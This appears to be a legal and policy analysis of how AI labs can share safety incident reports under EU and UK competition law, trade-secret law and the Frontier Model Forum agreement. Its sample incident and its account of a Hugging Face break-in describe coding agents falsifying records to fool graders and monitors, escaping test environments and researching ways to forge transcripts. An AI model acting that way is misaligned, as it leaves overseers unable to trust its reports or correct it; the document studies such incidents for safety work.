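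Until 2024, it was less clear whether an exchange could be a restriction by object if it served no wider cartel. The Portuguese competition authority had fined 14 banks, including the country's six largest, a total of €225 million for exchanging information over more than ten years. The European Court of Justice held that such an exchange could restrict competition by object, and left the final decision to the Portuguese court (*The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years*, 2024). Guyon and Klein (2024), in *The ECJ is Not Banking on Credit Institutions (Banco BPN Case)*, describe this as the Court's first such ruling on a "standalone" exchange. An authority can therefore condemn an exchange without showing that it was part of a cartel or actually affected the market.

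*Autonomer Informationsaustausch als bezweckte Wettbewerbsbeschränkung* (Wingerter, 2024) summarizes *Banco BPN* as a ruling on detailed monthly exchanges in concentrated markets with barriers to entry. The banks told one another their current and future lending terms and their individual production figures. The market for frontier models may be just as concentrated and hard to enter, but an occasional incident report describing a faulty grader has little in common with future lending terms. The ruling makes it riskier to share launch plans but changes little for technical warnings.

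### Sensitive information and the Commission's precautions

The 2023 guidelines treat information as commercially sensitive if a company in a competitive market would need to protect it to keep or improve its position. Prices are the clearest case, but costs, capacity, customers and plans to enter or leave a market can also qualify. Non-confidential technical issues that concern a whole industry, "such as standards or health and safety matters", generally do not qualify.

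That exception applies only to technical issues that are not confidential. A lab that shares an incident report privately instead of publishing it often does so because it considers some of the contents confidential. The exception would fit a general warning that graders should check an agent's record against a separate log, but it would fit less well if the lab attached the design of its own grader.

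Technical cooperation can also become unlawful when companies agree on how good their products should be. In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because German carmakers, while discussing technology for cleaning diesel exhaust, had agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. The guidelines cite the case to show that exchanging future product characteristics can be a restriction by object. Labs would run the same risk if their safety teams reached an understanding not to build stronger monitors than regulators required. The capability scores in the sample report also describe a future product, so sharing them is legally riskier in Europe than in the United States.

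The guidelines offer no safe harbor for information exchange, as JD Supra points out, so companies have to assess each exchange individually. The Commission suggests some precautions. Companies can send the information to a clean team, a small group that has no part in commercial operations and is bound by strict confidentiality rules. They can hire a trustee, an independent third party that collects the data and passes on only combined figures. The Commission also advises them to limit the exchange to what its purpose requires, keep minutes and record any objections.

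A clean team may be difficult to set up in a lab because the people who most need an incident report decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and so influence the launch date. The lab could let its engineers read the full report and give the people who approve releases only a list of checks to run. Combined figures are even less useful for a single incident.

An example in the guidelines, about shortages of essential medicines, is closer to what labs need. Producers want to share data on stocks and capacity so that they can increase supply. The Commission accepts this purpose and recommends that a consultant gather the data. Producers may exchange more than the combined results only if they need to. They must then share only what is indispensable, document it, avoid discussing prices and stop when the threat of shortages has passed. The scheme should also be open to every producer,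 including those outside the industry association. Labs could follow most of this pattern for an urgent flaw, with a separate record for each incident.

Open access matters because an exchange can also break Article 101 by disadvantaging outsiders. This is the European counterpart of Singh's objection to Project Glasswing. The Commission recommends fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory conditions for joining. These may include a fee or a duty to contribute data.

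Publication is usually safer, as it is under American law, but the guidelines do not treat it as an automatic defense, because companies can use public statements to signal their plans to one another. In a market with few competitors, the Commission would be suspicious of companies that continually published details, such as research costs, with no apparent benefit to consumers. A lab that publishes an incident therefore has reason to be careful about including the cost of the fix.

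### What Hua and Belfield concluded, and what has changed

Hua, a competition lawyer, and Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology. They concluded that sharing incidents publicly carries no competition risk, and that the risk of sharing them privately depends on whether rivals can learn anything strategically valuable. Information about a past safety test matters only if it reveals where a company's technology is going. But Hua and Belfield recognized that labs need to know about recent incidents, which are the most likely to reveal this.

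They recommended that labs publish incidents where possible and otherwise share the minimum necessary. They also suggested that a third party, such as the non-profit Partnership on AI, remove names and combine the data. If the third party passes on sensitive information without changing it, the companies are still exchanging that information.

They were more worried about a "heads-up", in which a lab tells rivals about a model before release so that the rivals can raise safety concerns. This reveals future plans and lets the labs agree on a delay, so it could be a restriction by object. An exemption would be hard to get, because the labs would need convincing evidence of the safety gain and would have to explain why an independent body could not review the model instead. A lab that warns rivals about a near miss in an unreleased model can easily give a heads-up without intending to.

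The article relied on guidelines that the Commission has since replaced. According to HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023), the Commission rewrote the chapter on information exchange to reflect recent cases and added guidance on which exchanges restrict competition by object. The new text took effect on July 21, 2023. Together with *Banco BPN*, it strengthens the warning about heads-ups, but the advice on incident sharing still holds.

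### The suspected cause and the launch date under Article 101

Field 5 of the sample report attributes the tampering to a grader that rewarded a clean record without checking it. A rival could not learn from this when the lab will launch its model or what it will charge, so sharing it is unlikely to be a restriction by object. An authority would have to show a likely harmful effect, which seems hard because a lab does not compete by keeping its graders' faults secret. If the authority did find harm to innovation, the lab could rely on Article 101(3), using the same product-quality argument it would make in the United States.

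Indispensability would be the least certain condition. On Hua and Belfield's reasoning, an authority might ask why a neutral body could not have passed on the warning. The lab could answer that a direct exchange is faster and lets the other lab's engineers ask questions, but it would need to record these reasons at the time of the exchange. The outcome is probably the same as under the rule of reason, but in the EU the lab has to prove indispensability once the authority has shown a restriction of competition.

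The new launch date in field 9 reduces uncertainty about when a rival will act, which is close to the Commission's description of a restriction by object. The exemption would almost certainly not apply, because the date isn't needed to repair a grader.

Lawyers in both systems would delete the launch date. If the lab left it in by mistake, an American plaintiff would have to prove that the labs had agreed to exchange such information and that competition suffered. A European authority might need to prove neither, because a single disclosure can be enough and the law presumes that the recipient used it. The authority would still have to consider the purpose and context of the exchange, and it might well ignore one stray line in a safety report. But the recipient could also be liable, so it has a reason to object in writing as soon as it notices the date.

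### The United Kingdom

British law is nearly the same in substance. Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements and concerted practices that may affect trade within the UK and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Section 9 of the Act contains the same four conditions for exemption. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can also fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

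British courts must generally follow principles that the European Court of Justice laid down before the end of 2020, though they may depart from them in some circumstances. *T-Mobile* therefore still carries great weight. *Banco BPN* came later, so British courts may consider it but need not follow it. The CMA now writes its own guidance on cooperation between competitors. It published a draft in January 2023, as Mondaq's *New EC Draft HBERs And UK Draft Horizontal Guidelines Shape Horizontal Agreements* reports, and adopted the final version that August.

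The CMA's 2023 and 2024 reviews of the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models that labs sell, deal mainly with market power, including control over computing and partnerships with large technology companies. They do not cover which safety information labs may share. By contrast, companies planning a joint environmental project can discuss it informally with the CMA and gain some protection from fines. The CMA could make a similar offer for AI safety without a new law.

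### Informal guidance and the reach of a US exemption

A lab that wants more certainty in the EU can ask the Commission for a guidance letter, which it may issue on a new or unresolved question. Incident sharing between labs seems to qualify. The letter would not bind the courts, but the Commission publishes such letters, so other labs could use it too. It is unclear whether any AI developer has asked for one on incident sharing.

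An American antitrust exemption would not fill this gap. Congress cannot change Article 101 or the Competition Act, which apply because of what happens in European and British markets. The labs also could not easily argue that American law had left them no choice, since an exemption permits sharing without requiring it. The European Commission says that even when public authorities encourage sharing, Article 101 still applies if companies can decide what to share. It says they should limit the exchange to what regulation requires. Reporting an incident to a regulator under the EU AI Act is different, because the regulator is not a competitor.

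When labs sell the same model worldwide, an exchange in the United States also affects competition in Europe. Even with a US antitrust exemption, they would have to remove launch dates, costs and customers' names from their reports or risk a European fine.

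## Trade secrets, contracts and other reasons to keep an incident confidential

Deleting the launch date, costs and customers' names from an incident report removes most of the antitrust risk. The remaining details are mainly about engineering, and the lab may have spent a great deal of money to learn them. Trade-secret law allows a lab to share its own secrets, but a careless disclosure can end their legal protection, and a rival that receives a secret may later be sued for using it. Contracts are stricter because they can prohibit a lab from sharing facts it learned from someone else.

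### What makes information a trade secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court when someone misappropriates it. The definition in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) covers financial, scientific, technical and engineering information of any form that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, lists actual secrecy as a separate condition but otherwise sets the same test.

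The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive, has nearly the same requirements. The information must be secret among people who normally deal with such information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The Directive does not specify those steps, but a company that cannot show it took any such steps may lose protection, according to *EU Trade Secrets Directive*, a guide by the law firm Winston & Strawn.

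Under both laws, knowledge of what goes wrong can be a trade secret. American lawyers call this negative know-how. A company that has spent heavily to learn that a method fails can save a rival the same expense by sharing what it learned, so the sample report's account of a faulty grader could qualify. A merely embarrassing fact is less likely to qualify in the United States, because a rival must be able to gain economic value from it. A European lab has slightly more room to claim such a fact as a secret, since the Directive's preamble counts information as valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests.

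Trade secret protection lasts only as long as the secrecy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no obligation to keep it confidential loses the property right in it. If a lab emails its grader's design to five rivals without any agreement, they may be free to use it and pass it on. A court can sometimes infer a duty of confidence from the circumstances, but the lab couldn't count on that. Publication ends the protection, and according to the Directive's preamble, the holder cannot then return to its earlier position.

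A lab therefore needs a confidentiality agreement before it sends any protected detail, and negotiating one during an incident delays the warning. A standing agreement like the Frontier Model Forum's removes that delay for members. A lab outside the Forum may have to wait while lawyers negotiate an agreement, even if it needs the warning urgently.

### What fields 2 to 8 could reveal

The model and its training stage (field 2) are secret only until launch, but labs guard them closely until then. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the evaluator puts information about unreleased models, including the fact that it is working with a particular developer, in its most restricted category. Staff refer to each model by an invented animal name, such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which lab made it.

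The capability scores (field 3) also lose most of their secrecy at launch. Before then, rivals would learn from a jump from 64% to 81% that the lab's current training approach works, and might spend money on something similar. Field 4 reveals part of what the lab trains its model on. A competitor could rent the same environment from the same vendor without having to find out for itself that software-repair exercises are worth the price.

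The reward design in field 5 is probably the most valuable secret in the report. The one-sentence version gives away little. But an engineer at another lab would want the grader's code, the reward for each result and some of the tasks, and these would let her copy the parts that worked as well as avoid the one that didn't.

Field 6 mentions an internal tool, the separate log. Checking one log against another is an old idea in computer security, so it cannot be a trade secret, though the choice of events to record might be. Field 7 describes a monitor with a serious weakness. Few rivals would want to copy the monitor, so its commercial value is low, and the lab's reasons to hide it have more to do with embarrassment and security.

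The repair in field 8 could be valuable if the tamper-proof record is hard to build. The six weeks and $12 million of computing also indicate the scale of the lab's training. OpenAI protected this kind of information when it reviewed the published analysis of the Hugging Face incident. One agent had named itself on the message board, and METR had to replace part of the name with "[big]" to protect intellectual property. Similar substitutions, such as "[large budget]", appear where agents told one another how much of their budget remained.

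As written, the sample report contains few valuable technical secrets. The trade-secret problem grows when the other lab's engineers ask follow-up questions, because answering them usefully means sharing code, settings and transcripts. A lab could therefore share the report fairly freely but still refuse the follow-up conversation that would make it most useful.

### The recipient's risk

Under American law, a company can misappropriate a trade secret even if it obtained the secret legitimately. It does so if it uses the secret without consent and has reason to know that the secret came with a duty to limit its use. Suppose a second lab receives the report on condition that it use the contents only for safety. It corrects its own grader, and its coding agent becomes both more honest and better at coding, because training no longer rewards faked work. The first lab could argue that its rival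 had used a safety warning to improve a product. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can add a penalty of up to twice the damages if the misappropriation was willful and malicious.

The second lab may also have been building a tamper-proof record before the report arrived. Both American and European law allow independent discovery, so the lab can still finish its own design. But it would have to convince a court that the design was its own, even though an email would show that the same team had received a rival's version a month earlier. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the team never see the report.

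Labs can reduce this risk by keeping dated records of their own work and by having someone outside the product team read the warning first. That person would pass on a list of checks to run, but not the rival's design. As with a clean team, the engineers who would understand the warning best do not read it. Some technology companies instead negotiate a residuals clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember. The clause protects the recipient well, but gives the lab sending the warning a reason to share less.

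A lab can also receive a secret from someone who had no right to share it, such as a vendor that breaks its contract with another lab. Under the Directive, the lab may not use the secret if it knew or should have known that the source had no right to share it. If the lab acted in good faith and found out later, a court may in suitable cases order it to pay compensation instead of banning the use, up to the royalty it would have paid for permission. This could be important to a lab that has already trained a model with a rival's method, because it cannot simply delete the method from the model.

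A lab that sued over a safety warning would look bad in public and discourage other labs from accepting warnings. The risk of a lawsuit is therefore small for a one-paragraph warning, but more serious for source code or a detailed design.

### Evaluators, customers and cloud providers

Several companies may each hold part of the evidence about one incident. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, and Hugging Face could see what had happened on its own servers. The agents had also used a customer's account at Modal, a cloud-computing company. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, while METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behavior. A non-disclosure agreement between any two such parties can keep the evidence they hold from everyone else.

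The terms for outside evaluators have become less restrictive. METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were "all under NDA", according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, and METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. Later arrangements required METR to submit certain reports to the company for approval. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies could not veto the industry-wide report. They could still redact or anonymize their own non-public information, and any company could leave the pilot without the public finding out if it left before approving the use of that information.

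For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each important deletion. This is much better than silent redaction, because readers at least know where to be careful. One commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the forum version of the analysis, still called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access and editorial independence like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. But Congress gave the Board its powers, and an evaluator that depends on a company's permission has little leverage to demand the same.

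These agreements also normally prevent an evaluator that sees the same flaw at two labs from telling either about the other, even though it may be the only organization that knows both have the problem. METR's internal rules make such a pattern harder to notice, because only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's output. Its staff may not comment on labs from non-public information, and its policy warns them that denying that they have access to a model can reveal something by exclusion. Labs would probably not give METR access without such rules, but under them a warning reaches other labs only if the first lab consents.

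Contracts with customers and vendors usually protect the other party's non-public information too. In the sample report, the lab found no tampering in the work of its two early customers, but the records it searched may contain those customers' code. The vendor in field 4 may regard the design of its test environment as its own trade secret, and it has an obvious reason not to want its name attached to an incident. The lab and the vendor could easily disagree about who caused a fault after a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular. If they do, the contract may prevent either from giving rivals its version of events. A cloud provider may hold the separate log that exposed the tampering.

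Such contracts commonly let a company disclose what the law requires, which covers mandatory reports to regulators but not voluntary warnings to rivals. The lab can ask for consent, but this takes time and the other party may refuse. A better solution for new contracts would be a clause that lets either party share the technical facts of a safety incident with other labs under stated conditions. Such a clause would be easy to add before an incident, when neither party has anything to hide yet.

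### Liability, privilege, personal data and share prices

The law firm Holland & Knight lists trade secrets, the allocation of liability, fiduciary duties and private lawsuits among the risks beyond antitrust for labs that agree to slow development. A lab's lawyers have similar worries about incident reports. Usually nobody can sue over a near miss, because it injured nobody, but a report of it proves that the lab knew about the fault. If a later model falsified a customer's records, the customer's lawyers would look for every earlier report of the behavior. They could also use such a report against another lab that received it and did nothing, which gives some labs a perverse reason not to ask for warnings.

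American law protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and documents prepared because of expected litigation. Sending a lawyer's analysis to a competitor would normally waive the protection for communications. Courts make an exception for parties with a common legal interest, but a shared wish for safer models may not qualify. The underlying facts are not privileged, so a lab can keep its lawyers' analysis internal and write a separate factual warning. Calling a whole investigation privileged may not protect it. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

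Personal data is a concern mainly in attachments. The sample report names companies but no individuals, while a raw transcript could include employees' names, email addresses or private messages. European data-protection law requires a legal basis for sharing these, and removing them from a transcript millions of words long is slow.

A delay to an important product may also affect share prices. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company are all publicly traded, and an employee who learned of the delay from a confidential report and traded on it could be guilty of insider trading. METR warns its staff not to bet on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. Deleting the launch date from the sample report would remove most of this risk.

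### How details of a failed safeguard could help attackers

Anyone who reads field 7 learns that the lab's monitor relies on a record that the agent can change. Until the lab fixes this, a reader who can influence the agent, such as a hostile outsider or a disloyal employee, knows how to hide what the agent does. Other labs with similar monitors would have the same weakness, so the warning may endanger them if it reaches attackers first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* gives this concern as a reason to share privately some safety tools that are too sensitive to release.

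METR's *Updates* describes two exercises, each three weeks long, that found new vulnerabilities in labs' internal monitoring of agents. METR researchers tested Anthropic's monitoring in an exercise published in March 2026, and they tested OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood in one published that October. Publishing the fact that both exercises found vulnerabilities lets other labs know that such tests are worthwhile without giving anyone a method of attack.

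AI models can also read what labs publish. During the Hugging Face incident, agents read the research paper describing their test and concluded that a scorer would inspect their transcripts. They were wrong, but the belief led them to research ways of falsifying those transcripts. A published account of a monitor's blind spot could help a future model evade the monitor, if the model found the account online or was trained on it.

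These arguments are much weaker once the labs concerned have fixed the vulnerability, and a lab that still cited security might be doing so to avoid embarrassment. They also do not apply to most of field 5. Knowing that a grader failed to compare two records helps an attacker very little unless the attacker can influence training.

### What each precaution costs the recipient

Redaction is the simplest way to protect a secret. The table shows how a cautious lawyer might rewrite fields 2 to 8 of the sample report before sending it to another lab.

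| Field | Before redaction | After redaction | What the recipient loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Model and stage | Unreleased model, last weeks of reinforcement learning | "A model in training" | When in training to look for the behavior |
| 3. Scores | 81%, against 64% for the current model | "A highly capable model" | The level of ability at which to start looking |
| 4. Task and vendor | Software repair in a named vendor's environment | "A coding exercise" | Whether it rents the same environment |
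| 5. Cause | Grader rewarded a clean record and never checked it | "A fault in the grading program" | The fault to look for |
| 6. Detection | Engineer saw a mismatch with a separate log | "Manual review" | A test it could run the same day |
| 7. Safeguard | Monitor read only a record the agent could change | "An automated monitor missed it" | The blind spot to look for in its own monitor |
| 8. Fix | Protected record and retraining, six weeks, $12 million | "Improved logging and further training" | Most of the design and the likely cost |

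The redacted version is almost useless. The recipient learns only that a coding agent misbehaved and a monitor missed it, which every safety team already expects to happen sometimes. A more careful editor would restore the causes in fields 5 to 7 as general statements, such as "the grader trusted a record that the agent could edit". That wording contains no code and probably no trade secret, yet an engineer could act on it immediately. The scores and the vendor's name are harder to generalize. The lab could instead ask the vendor to warn all its clients, so that other labs would not need to learn where the incident occurred.

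Redaction also makes an account harder to check. METR wants outside experts who investigate the worst incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Labs are most reluctant to give outsiders this kind of access. One compromise is to let a trusted reviewer read the full text and state publicly whether the deletions were justified, as METR did for an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Readers who cannot see the deleted passages then have more than the company's word to rely on.

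Delaying disclosure works for commercial details such as the launch date and the scores, and for security details that would expose an unrepaired system. It is a poor way to handle the cause of the incident, because another lab may train a model with the same fault during the delay. The design of the corrected grader is also as secret after the launch as before it, since customers cannot see how the lab trained the product.

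Combining many incidents hides which lab had which one. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. A total like this shows that the problem is widespread and can help a lab decide how many people to assign to it, but it doesn't show what to fix. Sorting the 44 cases by cause would make the list more useful, but rare causes might identify a single lab.

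Handling labels restrict who may read a report without changing its content. Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by FIRST, an international association of such teams. Red limits information to the individual recipients. Amber lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need it, and a stricter version of amber excludes the clients. Green allows sharing within a wider community, and clear allows publication. If the sample lab marked its report red, the recipient could not forward it to the engineer who maintains the grader, so the stricter amber would suit the report better. The labels only express the sender's expectations, so a lab that wants a right to sue needs a contract that makes them binding. The labels also do not by themselves limit how a reader may use the information.

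Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, members may use the information they receive only for nine categories of safety and security work, such as improving safeguards, evaluating models and repairing weaknesses in their own systems. One category covers safety-specific changes to how a company develops its models, so correcting a faulty grader should be allowed. But engineers who are unsure whether a change counts as safety or product improvement may ask a lawyer first or drop the idea. An agreement could prevent much of this uncertainty by stating that members may make a change to correct a reported fault even if it also improves the product.

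A neutral intermediary can read the full report, remove the lab's name and answer questions without putting the two labs in contact. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats the anonymity of reporters and the sharing of incident information as separate design choices. An intermediary could therefore explain the full cause of the tampering without revealing which lab reported it. But it may not understand the grader well enough to answer a technical question, and each exchange through it takes longer than a call between engineers. If the intermediary is a government body, the lab will also worry about freedom-of-information requests.

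Storing several labs' secrets in one place also creates a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An intermediary can limit the damage from a theft by deleting names and attachments once it has written the warning, but then it can't go back to the evidence when another lab reports something similar.

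### Where confidentiality and competition law conflict

A competition lawyer and a trade-secret lawyer would both delete the cost, the launch date and the customers' names from the sample report. The suspected cause, the detection method and the failed safeguard carry little antitrust risk, but the trade-secret lawyer would look most closely at any technical detail about them. Even with no antitrust risk, a lab would therefore still have reasons to withhold that detail, which is the most useful part of its report.

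A lab best protects a trade secret by telling as few people as possible and binding each of them by contract, but competition authorities prefer publication or open membership. Labeling a whole report "trade secret" makes it harder to use the European Commission's exception for technical safety matters. The label also doesn't exempt the lab from competition rules, which the European Union's trade secrets directive leaves unaffected.

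A lab can reduce the conflict by publishing the lesson of an incident and restricting access to the technical details. Once it has repaired its own grader or monitor, it could publish the advice that these tools should never rely on a record that the agent can edit. It would share the code, the transcripts and the design of the protected record only with labs that need them, under an agreement limiting their use. Publishing the advice gives up little or nothing that trade-secret law protects. A small lab outside the agreement would still learn that its grader needed correcting, though it would have to write the correction itself.

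## How the Frontier Model Forum shares information

The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement addresses both competition law and confidentiality by limiting what members discuss and what they may do with the information they receive. It is much less clear whether the agreement works for misalignment incidents, because the Forum's examples mostly describe people attacking or misusing models.

### The agreement and what the Forum has published about it

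Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and one of its tasks from the start was to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. All the members had signed an information-sharing agreement by March 28, 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

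Sharing under the agreement is voluntary. The Forum says the agreement enables members to share, and nothing it has published requires a member to report a particular incident. As far as outsiders can tell, a company could sign the agreement and read other members' warnings without sharing any of its own.

For about a year before the agreement was announced, the Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers to define what they would share and to set up legal protections. They limited sharing to major risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks.

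The Frontier Model Forum limits information sharing to a few well-defined risks, probably for two reasons. The limit helps with antitrust compliance, because companies that keep to those subjects have no occasion to mention prices or launch dates. It also has a practical benefit. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum says the limit lets it bring together the technical teams that work on those risks without flooding them with marginal information.

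The Forum does not appear to have published the agreement itself. The Forum's executive director called it a "side agreement" in testimony to a House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*), which suggests it is separate from the membership terms. The May 2026 brief is the fullest public account. It names the parties, the categories of information and the permitted uses, but does not explain how long members must keep a secret, whether they can use what they remember, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. These terms would determine how well the agreement protects a recipient from a later trade-secret claim.

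### The three categories

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its standing page on the subject, lists three kinds of information that members may share:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws may compromise the safety, security or intended functionality of a frontier model. The examples are jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), adversarial inputs, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) and other attempts to bypass safeguards.
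- Threats are directed at gaining unauthorized access to frontier models or manipulating them. The examples are potential attackers, their methods, and cyber-threat indicators, which are technical traces such as the internet address an attack came from.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples are abilities related to CBRN weapons, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy.

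One attack could produce information in all three categories. If a criminal group uses a prompt to make a model write destructive malware, the prompt exposes a vulnerability, the group is a threat, and the model's skill at writing malware is a capability of concern.

### What happens to a warning

If a researcher at one member company finds a jailbreak that probably works on other companies' models too, it belongs in the first category. The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared whole repositories of jailbreaks, so the researcher could send the prompts themselves as well as a description.

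The Forum says it has built a legal and technical system for exchanging information confidentially, which protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. It has not explained who at a company must approve a submission, whether the Forum's staff read it first, whether it goes to all five other members, how quickly recipients get it, or whether they learn who sent it.

In an early trial before the agreement took effect, the Forum briefed members on lessons from Anthropic's published reports of jailbreaks and OpenAI's published reports on people misusing its models. It directed the findings to researchers doing the same work at other companies. The trial gives some idea of how the Forum might pass warnings between companies, but it does not show how the Forum would handle confidential information, because the material was already public.

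Members that receive a warning about a jailbreak may use the jailbreak for nine purposes, including improving their defenses and tests. They may not use it solely to make a better product. Members have also used shared material to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

The missing details matter legally because antitrust risk is lower if the Forum's staff remove business information from reports than if engineers write directly to their counterparts at rival companies. The Forum can reasonably keep its security arrangements secret, but it could publish a one-page description of who reviews submissions without helping attackers.

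The May 2026 brief warns that information may never reach the people who need it if nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it. Members may well have assigned that responsibility privately. Who has it would matter for a misalignment incident, because the engineer who can correct a grader may not be on the security team that handles jailbreaks.

### Whether a misalignment incident fits

The Forum's public descriptions do not list deception, sabotage or loss of control among the categories of information members share. The May 2026 brief mentions loss of control only in its introduction, as one of the risks that make good information channels necessary.

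Model autonomy is the published example closest to a misalignment incident, but it is a capability, whereas an incident is something a model did against its developer's intentions. A model could be very capable of acting alone and still always follow its instructions, and the agent in the sample report needed very little ability to alter a record that nobody had protected. A lab could report under this category that its model can work unsupervised for two days, and leave out that the model falsified its logs on the second day.

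The Forum has not used autonomy as an example consistently either. Its slides for a government workshop on May 14, 2026, listed only CBRN and advanced cyber capabilities as examples of capabilities of concern. The slides also shortened the other lists, and the brief the Forum published two days earlier still included autonomy, so the omission probably does not reflect a change of policy. It does suggest that autonomy is not the first example the Forum thinks of.

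The definition of a vulnerability is more promising, because a grader that rewards falsified records certainly compromises a model's "intended functionality", even though all the examples in that category involve someone tampering with the model from outside. Members may also use shared information to improve systems that detect anomalous behavior, which would cover repairing a monitor that the model itself had fooled.

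The Forum has shown some interest in the problem in its other work. In January 2026, it published a brief on how well chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before answering, can be monitored. Reading this reasoning is one of the main ways to catch a model planning to deceive. But the Forum's latest effort to standardize warnings is a rating system for jailbreaks, which it proposed in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The system is modeled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. It scores a jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The draft is open for comment until December 21, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

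A common scale of this kind lets a recipient decide in minutes whether an incident needs an engineer's immediate attention. The sample incident could not be scored sensibly because it had no attacker. A scale for misalignment incidents would have to include other factors, such as whether the model concealed what it did and how many labs train with a similar grader.

### The sample report under the agreement

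The table compares each field of the sample report with the published categories. It was prepared without the text of the agreement, so it shows only how a careful lawyer would probably read those categories.

| Field | Closest category | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the model did | Capabilities of concern | Fits if hiding an action counts as model autonomy |
| 2. Model and training stage | None | Useful only as background |
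| 3. Capability scores | Capabilities of concern | A hacking score would fit; an ordinary coding score probably would not |
| 4. Task, environment and vendor | Vulnerabilities | Fits if the environment itself is faulty |
| 5. Suspected cause in training | Vulnerabilities | Fits the definition but none of the examples |
| 6. How it was caught | None | A lab could share the check as a safety protocol |
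| 7. Which safeguard failed | Vulnerabilities | Fits well, because the blind spot is exploitable |
| 8. The fix and its cost | None | A lab could share the fix as a safety protocol, but not the cost |
| 9. Effect on the release date | None | Outside the agreement |
| 10. Customers affected | None | Outside the agreement |

Fields 6 and 8 of the table are based on the Forum's statement that members have exchanged "enhanced safety protocols". These do not obviously belong to any of the agreement's three categories, so the members seem to interpret the agreement fairly broadly.

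The agreement excludes the same fields that an antitrust lawyer would delete. Read generously, it covers the cause, the detection method and the failed safeguard. It is less clear whether the incident as a whole is serious enough to qualify, because it happened in a software-repair exercise and involved nothing like a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. One lab might argue that an agent that hides its actions becomes a danger to the public as soon as it has access to something important, while another might file the same incident as an ordinary bug.

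This uncertainty could discourage a lab from sharing. If a report falls outside the agreement's categories, the lab cannot be sure that the limits on use and disclosure apply, and it may have given its secrets to a rival without protection. The brief adds to the confusion because it recommends voluntary sharing as the better channel for near misses in general, yet near misses are not a category in the Forum's own agreement.

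The members could remove most of the doubt by adding one example, such as "model behavior that evades monitoring", to the list of vulnerabilities. They have said they intend to refine the system over time, but the three categories on the Forum's standing page are essentially the same as in March 2025.

### What members have shared

In its February 2026 update, the Forum said that members had successfully shared information in the categories it covers, and that this had supported their efforts to make models safer and more secure. The May brief went further and claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document describes a specific improvement or states how many warnings members exchanged.

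Meserole added little detail in June, when he told Congress that the Forum had established its sharing system and allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations. The $10 million is grant funding, so it doesn't show how many warnings members have shared. He also argued that channels should concentrate on signal rather than volume. That is a fair objection to judging the Forum by its number of messages, since one warning about a widely used grader could be more useful than a thousand jailbreaks that every lab has already blocked. But the Forum could still report how many warnings led a member to change something, without identifying the member.

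In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) concluded that the details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear. The Forum's two later accounts described the kinds of material covered and the permitted uses, which answered part of that criticism. Outsiders still can't check whether all six members contribute, how long a warning takes to arrive, or whether any warning has ever concerned a misaligned model. In May, the Forum promised more updates over the coming months, but as of September 10, its list of publications included no progress update on sharing after February's.

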